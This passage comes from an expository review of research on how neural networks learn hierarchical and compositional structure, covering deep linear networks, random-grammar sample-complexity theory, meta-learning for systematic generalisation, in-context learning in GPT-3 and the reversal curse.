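Only the deeper network learns the broad distinctions well before the fine ones. While learning, it also makes mistakes that nothing in the data supports. For example, its final prediction that a salmon flies is 0, the sum of 0.25 from the first mode, 0.25 from the animal–plant mode, and −0.5 from the canary–salmon mode. The network learns the negative contribution last, so the prediction rises to about 0.3 before it falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children's belief that worms have bones.

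They showed that deep linear networks learn broad divisions before finer ones even beyond toy examples. In their general model, each property passes down a family tree of items, with a small chance of changing at every branch. Data of this kind always have larger singular values for the broader divisions, so a deep linear network learns those first. Earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had produced the same order, which suggests that the explanation also applies to them, though the proof covers only linear networks.

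### New facts and separate domains

Once the network has arranged its items, it can extend a new fact from a single example. Suppose it learns that the canary has some new property, and training adjusts only the weights that lead from the middle layer to that property. If *hᵢ* is the middle layer's activity for the canary and *hⱼ* its activity for another item, the network's prediction for the other item is

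ŷⱼ = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / |hᵢ|²

When the network has learned only what all four items share, it extends a new property of one item fully to the other three, the salmon, the oak and the rose. After it has learned to tell animals from plants, the prediction stays at 1 for the salmon but falls to 0.21 for the two plants. At the end of training, it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the plants. Children's guesses about new properties also become more specific with age. The network's generalization is a form of one-shot learning, but it relies on slow earlier learning and follows overall similarity instead of a rule.

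A network can learn a separate mode for a distinction that cuts across categories, such as "male" and "female", which apply to animals from very different branches of the tree. Such a mode lets the network share knowledge between domains that have properties in common. Saxe and colleagues do not treat domains with the same shape but different contents, such as Hinton's English and Italian families, but their equations imply that a linear network would gain nothing from the shared shape. If the domains share no items and no properties, the table splits into two unconnected blocks, and each block's modes grow at the speed set by their own singular values. The second domain would therefore take as long to learn as the first. Hinton's network could do better because both families used the same relationship terms and its units were nonlinear.

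The theory also assumes small training steps and nearly uncorrelated input patterns. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that a linear network cannot handle computations that depend on context or that attach items to roles in an event. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection centred on attaching items to roles.

Categories can also be too small to learn, however long training lasts. For a category of *Kₒ* items that tend to share *K_f* properties, hidden among *Nₒ* items and *N_f* properties in all, Saxe and colleagues defined the coherence

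C = SNR · Kₒ · K_f / √(Nₒ · N_f)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. The network learns the category only if C exceeds 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, it can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 properties (C = 1.26) but not one of 30 items that share 30 (C = 0.71). In the theory of how many examples a grammar requires, learning also depends on whether a signal stands out from noise.

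### A grammar with random rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial grammars with randomly drawn rules. A grammar has *n* classes, which are labels such as "dog" or "car". Each class can expand into any of *m* different groups of *s* symbols, each of those symbols can expand into any of *m* groups of *s* symbols from the next level down, and so on for *L* levels. The learner receives the bottom row and the class label, but none of the symbols in between. No group can come from two different symbols, so a group always identifies its parent.

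Take n = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, with eight different symbols at each level. A class expands into two symbols, then four, then eight. Generating one string takes one choice at the top, two at the next level and four at the last, each among eight options. Every class therefore has 8⁷ possible strings, and the eight classes together have

8 · 8⁷ = 8⁸ = 16,777,216

Since there are only 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) ways to write eight symbols in a row, every possible string belongs to exactly one class. A learner that memorised strings would have to see a large share of them. Cagnetta and colleagues found that a deep network needs only about *n·mᴸ* examples, which here is 8 · 8³ = 4,096.

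### Where the number comes from

Consider the first two symbols of the string. For a given class, three choices determine this pair, one at each level, so there are 8³ = 512 routes to it. The routes lead to 64 possible pairs, an average of eight routes per pair. Because the rules are random, the real number for a particular class and pair differs from eight by about √8, or 35 per cent. Some pairs are therefore more common in one class than in another, and this difference is the signal. In general its relative size is

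signal ≈ 1/√(mᴸ / (m·v))

where *v* is the number of symbols per level.

The network has to estimate these frequencies from its training set. With *P* examples, about P/(n·m·v) of them belong to a given class and begin with a given pair. A count of *k* random events is typically off by about √k, so the relative error is

noise ≈ 1/√(P / (n·m·v))

The signal stands out once the noise is smaller, which happens when

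P / (n·m·v) > mᴸ / (m·v), or P > n·mᴸ

The vocabulary size cancels out. With 4,096 examples, each combination of class and pair occurs about eight times, and signal and noise are both about 35 per cent. This argument treats the routes as independent, but a fuller calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues gives the same result. In their experiments, convolutional networks with one more layer than the grammar had levels needed close to n·mᴸ examples to reduce their error to a tenth of that of random guessing, across many values of *n*, *m* and *L*.

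### How frequencies reveal interchangeable groups

Suppose the symbol A can expand into "c f" or "h b". The choice between them does not depend on the class. If "c f" is a third more common than average in class 1 and a fifth less common in class 2, then so is "h b". Pairs produced by different symbols almost always differ in how their frequencies vary across classes. A learner can therefore find interchangeable pairs by comparing how often they occur in each class, without ever seeing A.

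After grouping the pairs, the learner can replace each one with a label for its parent, which shortens a string of eight symbols to four. It can then repeat the method on the next level. To check whether networks do something similar, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped pairs in the input for interchangeable ones and measured how much the activity in each layer changed. In the grammar with n = m = 8 and L = 3, such swaps stopped affecting the activity in the second and higher layers at about the training-set size where the test error fell. These networks therefore formed a hierarchical representation without being shown the hidden symbols.

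Shallow networks did much worse. On grammars with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. Such a network has to connect whole strings to classes because it has no further layers in which to combine the groups it has found. Deep networks also failed when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move and the network learns no new features.

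They also built grammars in which every pair was equally common in every class. A deep network with a suitable design then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all strings. A simple example is judging whether a row of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, because no part of the row gives any hint of the answer. The theory therefore explains success on hierarchical data only where the small parts carry some information about the whole.

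Cagnetta and colleagues checked the formula against CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They assumed three levels and 5 to 15 expansions per feature, for which the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, about what modern networks need. But nobody has measured either number for photographs, and other plausible values would give very different results.

### A proof, and more realistic grammars

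The signal-and-noise argument shows when the information is available, but not that a network will learn it through training. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn these grammars from roughly *mᴸ* examples in a manageable number of steps. The proof applies to a network that already groups the input symbols as the grammar does and is trained one layer at a time, whereas ordinary training adjusts all layers together. So far, only experiments and informal arguments support the claim that shallow networks need vastly more examples.

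In real sentences, phrases vary in length and a word can belong to more than one kind of phrase. In "the complex houses", for instance, "houses" may be a noun or a verb. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let symbols expand into either two or three others, so that the learner must also work out where each group begins and ends. If each symbol has *m₂* expansions of length two and *m₃* of length three, and *p₂* is the probability of a two-symbol expansion, they predict that a network needs about

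P ≈ (p₂²/2)^(1−L) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

When both lengths are equally likely, each extra level multiplies the number of examples needed by 8·m₂. Convolutional networks, transformers and a network designed around the two lengths all followed the predicted growth, but on grammars with three levels the specially designed network needed far fewer examples than the transformer. This resembles the advantage that McCoy and colleagues found when they built the correct trees into a network. All branches in these grammars still have the same depth, so a phrase cannot contain another phrase of its own kind, whereas an English clause can contain another clause.

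Some expressions are also much more common than others in real text. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) gave the *k*-th most common expansion a probability proportional to k^−(1+a). After a long initial phase whose length depends on the hierarchy, the classification error then falls in proportion to P^(−a/(1+a)), where P is the number of training examples, instead of dropping suddenly. With a = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples. The remaining errors come from rare expansions, which the network cannot deduce from common ones.

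### Predicting the next symbol

Language models learn without class labels. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, therefore trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the ones before it. The useful signal is now the correlation between that symbol and earlier groups, which weakens with distance in the tree. For two symbols whose closest common ancestor lies *ℓ* levels up, it becomes detectable at about

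P_ℓ ≈ v · m^(2ℓ−1)

There are *v* possibilities for the ancestor, *m* for its expansion, and *m²* for each further level, because both branches make a choice there. (In the grammar with n = m = 8 this signal is missing, since every string is possible and the last symbol could be anything.)

With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, and ignoring a constant factor, about 256 examples are enough to use the one symbol before the last, about 16,000 to use the three symbols before the last, and about a million to use the seven before the last. Transformers trained on this grammar improved in steps near these thresholds. With many levels, the steps add up to a smooth power law, or scaling law, in which the prediction error falls by a constant factor each time the data grow by a constant factor.

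The theory implies that a model trained on more data can use a longer stretch of preceding text. Cagnetta and Wyart tested this on lines from Shakespeare and articles from Wikipedia, using models that read one character at a time. As predicted, adding data stopped improving models with a short context sooner than models with a long one. In the Shakespeare text, doubling the usable context took about seven times as much data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had reported a related pattern within a single training run, in which a model learned short-range information before longer-range correlations.

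*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) reports that convolutional networks improve faster with data than transformers on these grammars. Convolutional networks treat every position the same way, which matches how the grammar applies its rules and gives them access to stronger correlations.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, then dropped the artificial grammar and predicted the scaling law of language models from two measurements of ordinary text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance *d* between them, as d^(−β). The other is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows to *d* tokens, as d^(−γ). With *P* tokens of training text, a model can use a context of about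 P^(1/(2β)) tokens, so the avoidable part of its error should shrink as

error ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | About 42 times as much |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | About 140 times as much |

The predictions matched the learning curves of transformers the researchers trained from scratch. This match is the best evidence that the account applies to real language. But the test is not fully independent, because the researchers had to estimate γ from trained networks. The usable context in these experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, while current models handle more than 100,000.

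### Predicting one's own representations

If distance weakens the signal, a closer target could help the learner. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, studied networks that predict their own internal representations of nearby parts of the input instead of the raw symbols. Such a network first groups the visible symbols, then treats the groups as new symbols and predicts groups from groups, so the path between clue and target is just as short at every level. Korchinski and colleagues proved that a clustering method of this kind recovers the hidden symbols below the top level from about *v·m³* examples, almost regardless of depth, while learning by filling in masked symbols takes about *v·m^(L+1)*.

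With *v* = 32 and *m* = 8, the new method needs about 16,000 examples for any number of levels. Filling in masked symbols needs about 131,000 with three levels and 8.4 million with five. A network trained by ordinary gradient descent showed the same growth with *m* as the clustering method. The researchers suggest that learning from raw tokens may be one reason language models need so much more text than children. That is still a hypothesis, since the proof concerns random grammars with a fixed tree and nobody has shown that children learn as the new method does.

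### Why people need so few

In the experiment by Lake, Linzen and Baroni, adults learned the made-up words "fep" and "kiki" from only 14 examples. Someone who knows what "fep" does to "dax" can apply it to "zup" straight away. The Random Hierarchy Model cannot explain this, because in its random grammar the expansions of one symbol give no clue to those of another, and a person, like a network, would have to see each of them. The model contains interchangeable groups of symbols, but no rule such as "repeat whatever came before", which applies to any number of symbols. It therefore explains why a network needs thousands of examples to learn arbitrary rules, but not why networks also needed so many for regular ones.

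The training and test strings also come from the same grammar, with the same frequencies, so the formulas do not cover out-of-distribution tests such as the "jump" commands in SCAN. Both theories start with an untrained network, whereas the adults in the experiment had prior knowledge. The linear network's prediction about the canary's new property shows how earlier learning can help a network generalize widely from one example, but only among items and categories it has already learned. Neither theory models a learner that moves from one grammar to another, where practice at learning rules might reduce the number of examples needed.

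## Training on many related tasks, 2019 to 2025

A network that has learned many small grammars might need fewer examples to learn the next one if the grammars have something in common. Starting in 2019, researchers tested this form of meta-learning on tasks they generated from abstract rules. They hoped a network would learn a preference for such rules from the tasks, without anyone having to build it in.

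As in MAML, the network learns about one task in an inner loop, such as one invented language, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to improve that learning over thousands of tasks. MAML changes the weights in the inner loop too. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) also describes a version in which the weights stay fixed during a task, and the network holds what it has learned in its activity, which changes with every example.

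The outer loop may strengthen a preference for the rules behind the tasks or for shortcuts that usually accompany those rules, and a high score on new tasks of the same kind doesn't show which preference it strengthened.

### Boards with the same statistics but no rule

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues used a simple game to tell them apart in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2023). The player sees a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles with one red tile showing. Each click uncovers a red or blue tile, and the aim is to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Each board is a separate task, and its red tiles form a pattern that follows one of eight rules: copy (a shape appears twice), symmetry, rectangle, connected, tree, pyramid, cross or zigzag.

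For each rule, the researchers also made "task metamers", boards that no rule produced but whose statistics nearly match those of the rule-made boards. (In vision research, metamers are colours that look identical although the light differs.) They first trained a small network on rule-made boards to predict the colour of one hidden tile from the other 48, which it typically got right 95 to 99 per cent of the time. They then generated the metamers by Gibbs sampling, using the network's predictions to redraw one tile at a time.

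The procedure starts with a board of random colours. It hides one tile, takes the network's estimate of the probability that the tile is red, say 0.9, and colours the tile red with that probability. One sweep repeats this for each of the 49 tiles, and the board is finished after 20 sweeps. By then each tile fits its surroundings about as well as on a rule-made board, although no step draws a rectangle or copies a shape. Kumar and colleagues compared the two sets of boards on the balance of red and blue, and on how often adjacent pairs and triples of tiles matched in colour. They found significant differences only for pyramid and symmetry.

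Fifty people played each of the 16 sets of boards, 800 people in all, with only a short explanation beforehand. Recurrent networks trained on each set for two million games and then played new boards from the same set. The score was the number of blue tiles uncovered, compared with the number uncovered by a program that clicks at random next to known red tiles. In the table, *t* is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and values above about 2 rarely arise by chance.

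| Comparison | Better result | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on rule-made boards and on metamers | Rule-made boards | 13.8 | < 0.001 |
| Networks on rule-made boards and on metamers | Metamers | 4.9 | < 0.001 |
| People and networks on rule-made boards | People | 13.2 | < 0.001 |
| People and networks on metamers | No significant difference | 1.0 | 0.34 |

Some rules were exceptions. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on the matching metamers, perhaps because symmetry is hard to notice when most of the board is covered. Networks did better on rule-made boards than on metamers for the rectangle and the cross. People outscored networks on every rule except the cross. On the metamers, networks outscored people in seven of the eight sets, but not in the overall average.

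Some networks trained only on rule-made boards did better on metamers, which they had never seen, than on new boards made by their own rule. Three other designs, including a transformer, also did better on metamers on average. On one half-finished symmetrical board, a network favoured a tile that symmetry required to be blue, while most people chose one that had to be red.

Training on thousands of boards made by one rule therefore did not give these networks a reliable preference for that rule. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. A neural network made the metamers, so they may contain patterns that other networks pick up easily. People also had a lifetime's knowledge of rectangles and pyramids. The experiment is good evidence that people and networks played differently, but it doesn't show that the networks would have failed to learn the rule after richer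 training.

### Adding descriptions to the training

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tested one kind of richer training. To get boards that reflect what people find simple, they ran Gibbs sampling with people in place of the network. Each person saw a 4 × 4 board with one tile covered and guessed the tile's colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next person saw the updated board with a different tile covered. A network trained on the resulting boards then generated a matched set of control boards. As before, a game-playing network did better on the control boards, even though it had trained on the boards from people.

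The researchers then trained the game-playing network to also predict, as it played, a list of numbers that represented a description of the hidden board. People wrote some of the descriptions, using phrases such as "U shape". Others were generated automatically and listed the position of every red tile. The researchers also tried programs for drawing the board, with and without a library of reusable routines that the program-writing system had built up from earlier boards.

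| What the network also had to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards |
| The colours of all the tiles | No significant difference |
| A list of the red tiles | Control boards |
| People's descriptions | Boards from people |
| Programs without reusable routines | No significant difference |
| Programs with reusable routines | Boards from people |

People's descriptions improved the network's play on the boards from people but worsened it on the control boards, so they did not simply make it a better player overall. Both kinds of description that worked use concepts to shorten what they describe. The game-playing network kept the same basic design throughout, so changing its training was enough to shift its preference. However, the concepts came from people or from a system that already worked with symbols, not from the network's own play.

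### A new grammar in every episode

In a 2019 study, adults learned the invented words "fep", "blicket" and "kiki" from 14 examples, while ordinary recurrent networks got almost nothing right. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer for this task using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality.

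Each training episode had its own randomly generated grammar, in which four words stood for one colour each and three worked as functions. In one episode, "lug" might take a word *u* before it and a phrase *x* after it and produce *x u x u u*. With red before "lug" and blue after it, the answer would be blue, red, blue, red, red. The network received a set of examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the right row of circles. In the next episode "lug" meant something else, so the network could not succeed by remembering its meaning. Lake and Baroni made sure that none of the 100,000 training episodes used the grammar of the language that people had learned. They then fixed the weights and tested the network on that language.

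| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that treated every word as one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's scores come from answers sampled according to the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs made no mistakes. Lake and Baroni deliberately created part of the network's resemblance to people by mixing human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well.

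They also applied the method to SCAN by changing the meanings of words from one episode to the next. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 per cent of the "jump" test wrong, while one trained with meta-learning got 0.22 per cent wrong. But the meta-trained network got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

Lake and Baroni accept the criticism that the network succeeds only on the kind of task it has practised. They say it can answer a question that requires a new combination, as long as the episode as a whole resembles the training episodes. They conclude that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle episodes outside that range. The range depends on what the training episodes include. In the colour task, they gave the network practice with longer answers, and it usually handled them.

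Lake and Baroni present the work as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It shows that a standard network can become as systematic as people on this task. Fodor and Pylyshyn also objected that a network could just as well lack the ability, which is still true, since the same architecture failed after ordinary training. This objection is weaker if people acquire the ability through practice too. Lake and Baroni note that children's ability to combine functions seems to change between infancy and preschool age, but they do not suggest that children practise on thousands of artificial grammars.

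### The order of the examples

People also learn better from some sequences of examples than from others. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022), participants used a coloured shape to work out the hidden spot where they should drag a pirate figure. In one version, the colour might give the horizontal position and the shape the vertical position. In the other, the two features gave the distance and direction from the centre. Five colours and five shapes made 25 cues. Participants received feedback on nine and had to work out the other 16.

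Some participants trained on one colour in all five shapes and one shape in all five colours, so that only one feature changed at a time. For others, both features changed with every cue. In the horizontal–vertical version, 47 of 63 people generalised to the new cues when one feature changed at a time, compared with 21 of 61 when both changed. The order of the cues mattered even when the researchers chose the training cues the same way for everyone. When all the cues for one feature came together, 47 of 58 people generalised, compared with 36 of 60 when the cues came in random order. The differences were smaller in the distance–direction version.

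Standard networks did not benefit from these orders. In the first experiment, the only networks that generalised were some of those trained with both features changing at once, the reverse of the human pattern. Across all conditions, 72 per cent of the people who had learned the nine training cues well enough generalised, compared with 11 per cent of networks. The networks could move the figure sideways, up and down, around the centre or outwards. Many mixtures of these movements lead to the nine trained spots, but most of them give wrong answers for new cues.

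Dekker and colleagues then added a gate to each connection, which opened only when a feature of the cue and a movement of the figure repeatedly changed together. The gated networks generalised about as often as people overall, and also did better when one feature changed at a time. They did much worse than people in one condition, the distance–direction version with both features changing at once.

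The improvement suggests that the standard network lacked a mechanism, but a special gate is not the only way to produce the effect. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network could acquire the same behaviour through meta-learning. After practice on many related tasks, the network generalised to new combinations of colours and animals, and it did better when the examples were grouped.

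### Copying the preferences of a Bayesian learner

Researchers who know which preference they want can choose the practice tasks to match it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, which a journal published in 2025, took their target from a Bayesian learner. Such a learner gives every possible rule a probability before it sees any data, called the prior, and then combines it with how well the rule fits the data:

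P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) · P(rule)

McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of formal languages from a prior that gives more probability to languages with short definitions, then used MAML to train a recurrent network on them. They call this "inductive bias distillation". A formal language is a set of strings, defined here by a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" defines the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

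They then tested the network on 56 languages it had not practised on. An identical network without the practice needed about ten times as many examples as an existing Bayesian learner to reach a given score, while the practised network came close to the Bayesian learner's efficiency. The practised network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

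This speed made it possible to train the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. With all of this text, the practice only slightly lowered the network's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text more, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The practised network was also generally better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". A published comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that these simulations do not show rapid learning of English, and the small gain on the full text supports that objection.

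It is also unclear whether the network acquired the preference for short definitions. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found no such preference in networks trained this way, but did find evidence of useful mechanisms, such as counters. Training on a single language could help as much as training on 5,000, if learning that language required such a mechanism.

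Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, tested how far the network could count, using the language in which some number of As precedes the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As each, the network had a perfect score on the 25 most common strings, the measure McCoy and Griffiths had used. It predicted the end of the string correctly up to 38 As and failed at every greater length up to 1,000. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The rule found by the Bayesian learner works at any length, and recurrent networks of this type can represent it.

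Well and colleagues also found that the network became worse at predicting unseen strings when they trained it on a language for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had. Meta-learning had given the network good starting weights, but the later training only reduced its error on the examples, and nothing stopped it from gradually memorising them. A Bayesian learner, by contrast, continues to weigh its prior against the data throughout learning.

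### Differences between people

The averages for people hide large individual differences. In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021), Nam and McClelland taught 271 adults who were new to Sudoku one step in solving it. Each participant had to find the digit for a marked cell by working out which missing digit could go nowhere else in the same row or column. Participants went through one worked example and then 25 practice puzzles with explanations of their mistakes.

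Only 88 of them learned to solve the puzzles reliably. By the tenth practice puzzle, more than 90 per cent of these 88 seemed to be using a successful method. They also transferred the method well. New digits made no measurable difference, and a switch between rows and columns only briefly lowered their accuracy, to 85 per cent. Most could explain a valid method in words.

The 88 included none of the 40 participants who had taken neither algebra nor geometry at high school. This is a correlation based on self-reports, and the two subjects accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. The correlation fits Nam and McClelland's suggestion that people gradually learn how to turn instructions and explanations into explicit rules.

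For comparison, Nam and McClelland trained a network designed for Sudoku. It needed 300 different puzzles and tens of thousands of presentations to match the successful participants. Its design treats all positions alike, so it transferred perfectly to new rows, columns and cells, but it solved no puzzles with new digits. When they changed the design to treat all digits alike as well, the network needed only 25 different puzzles and transferred to new digits, though it still needed about 40,000 presentations.

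### Missing experience or missing machinery?

The transformers that failed on "jump" had the same architecture as those that succeeded, so the failure came from gaps in their training. The same is probably true of other tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts.

Length is a harder case. The recurrent network could have represented an exact counter and was trained on thousands of languages, yet its counting still broke down. More varied training data might help, but the decline with longer training suggests that the learning procedure is also part of the problem, because it does not favour an exact rule over an approximate one.

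The successful training also depended on people who already knew which rules mattered and used them to generate thousands of tasks. Such training has helped little on clearly different tasks. The best counterexample is McCoy and Griffiths's network, which trained on languages with at most ten symbols and then handled nested English phrases somewhat better.

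## Few-shot learning in large language models and where it fails, 2020 to 2026

Lake and Baroni created 100,000 small practice tasks to teach their network how to learn new ones. In 2020, GPT-3 acquired a similar ability just by learning to predict text. It could perform many tasks after being given a few examples in its input.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the term in-context learning for learning a task only from the text in the model's input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a user writes a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, and the model continues with the French. Until then, the usual method was fine-tuning, which trains a model's weights further on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. GPT-3 used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in its input.

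On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 with one example and 71.2 with several. The last score was higher than that of any fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. But one trivia question doesn't contain the answer to the next, so the examples can only have shown GPT-3 what sort of answer to give, while the facts came from pretraining.

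Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. They also tested it on tasks that its training text was unlikely to contain, such as removing random symbols from a word. Examples helped on these tasks too, and helped large models more than small ones. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, including ANLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

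### What kind of training produces the ability

A rare name may be missing from thousands of pages and then occur twenty times in one article. Chan, Santoro and colleagues suspected that training on such clusters, or "bursts", teaches a model to use its context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), they tested this with Omniglot characters in place of words.

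Chan and colleagues gave their transformer eight characters, each followed by its label, and trained it to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could either use the label it had learned earlier in training or copy it from the context. In the other sequences, the characters were random, and the network usually had to rely on learned labels. To find out which method a trained network used, they showed it two characters that were not in its training data, with four examples of each and randomly chosen labels. Labels learned in training don't help in this test, and guessing would be right half the time.

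Networks trained on more bursty sequences learned better from context but remembered labels less well. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which makes each one rarer, had the same effect. Learning from context also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences but kept the same label within each one, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a text.

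Large language models both remember facts and learn from context, whereas these networks did one at the expense of the other. The difference came from how common each character was. In many languages, the frequency of the word with rank *x* is roughly proportional to

1/x^α, with α close to 1

Chan and colleagues trained networks on 12,800 characters with different values of α. At α = 0, where all characters are equally common, the network learned from context but remembered nothing. At α = 1, where the ten most common characters made up about 29 per cent of draws, the network remembered those ten and could still learn new characters from context. At α = 3, where the three most common characters made up 97 per cent of draws, the network largely lost the ability to learn from context.

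Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never did better than chance on the new characters, whatever settings the researchers tried.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many different tasks a transformer must see before it can solve new ones. In their experiment, a task is a list *w* of eight hidden numbers. The network sees up to 16 inputs *x* with their outputs *y* = *w*·*x* plus noise, and predicts the output for the next input.

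As with "ga ti ga", a list and a general rule both fit the training data. A network could store all the training tasks and average them, giving each task a weight that depends on how well it fits the examples in the prompt:

exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it could calculate *w* directly from the examples by ridge regression, a standard method. With a single hidden number, the estimate is

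ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the only training tasks were *w* = 1 and *w* = 3, and a new task has *w* = 2.5. The prompt contains two examples, *x* = 1 with *y* = 2.5 and *x* = 2 with *y* = 5, and σ² is 0.25. The list method chooses *w* = 3, which fits the examples far better than *w* = 1, and predicts *y* = 12 for *x* = 4. Ridge regression estimates *w* as 12.5/5.25 = 2.38 and predicts 9.5. The right answer is 10. With more examples, ridge regression gets closer to 10, but the list method still predicts 12.

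With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved increasingly like ridge regression. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data per task made the network more like the list method, and above it, more like ridge regression. The shift to ridge regression is surprising because the list method always gives the lower error on the training tasks. A penalty on large weights lowered the turning point, and in a smaller transformer it was about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks. Both results suggest that a network learns the general rule, ridge regression, when a long list is hard to store. That can't be the whole explanation, since the network also did better on new tasks than a list with blurred entries.

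The new tasks in this experiment had new hidden numbers, but they were all linear and came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Chan and colleagues also presented their new characters in a familiar kind of task. Both experiments show that a transformer can learn something from context that it never saw in training, when the task is of a kind it was trained on.

### Facts that a model recalls in one direction

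A model can use information in its prompt only while the prompt is there. To retain a fact, the model has to learn it in training, but models turned out to use facts learned that way less flexibly than facts in the prompt.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts for each word order and 30 paraphrases of each fact. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions.

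| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question gave the description, GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders in the training data did not help. Yet a model such as GPT-4 easily draws the reverse conclusion when the original statement is in its prompt. The models could therefore make the inference, but training on a statement did not lead them to make it.

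Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

The way these models learn explains much of the failure. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the description more likely after the name, but doesn't train the model to produce the name after the description. Networks in the 1990s had a similar problem with the syllable "wo". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact also requires inverting the relation between its two ends, so "is the mother of" has to become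 "is the child of".

Several changes to training reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, and 0 per cent for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. Their models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. They argued that collecting more text would not be enough, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

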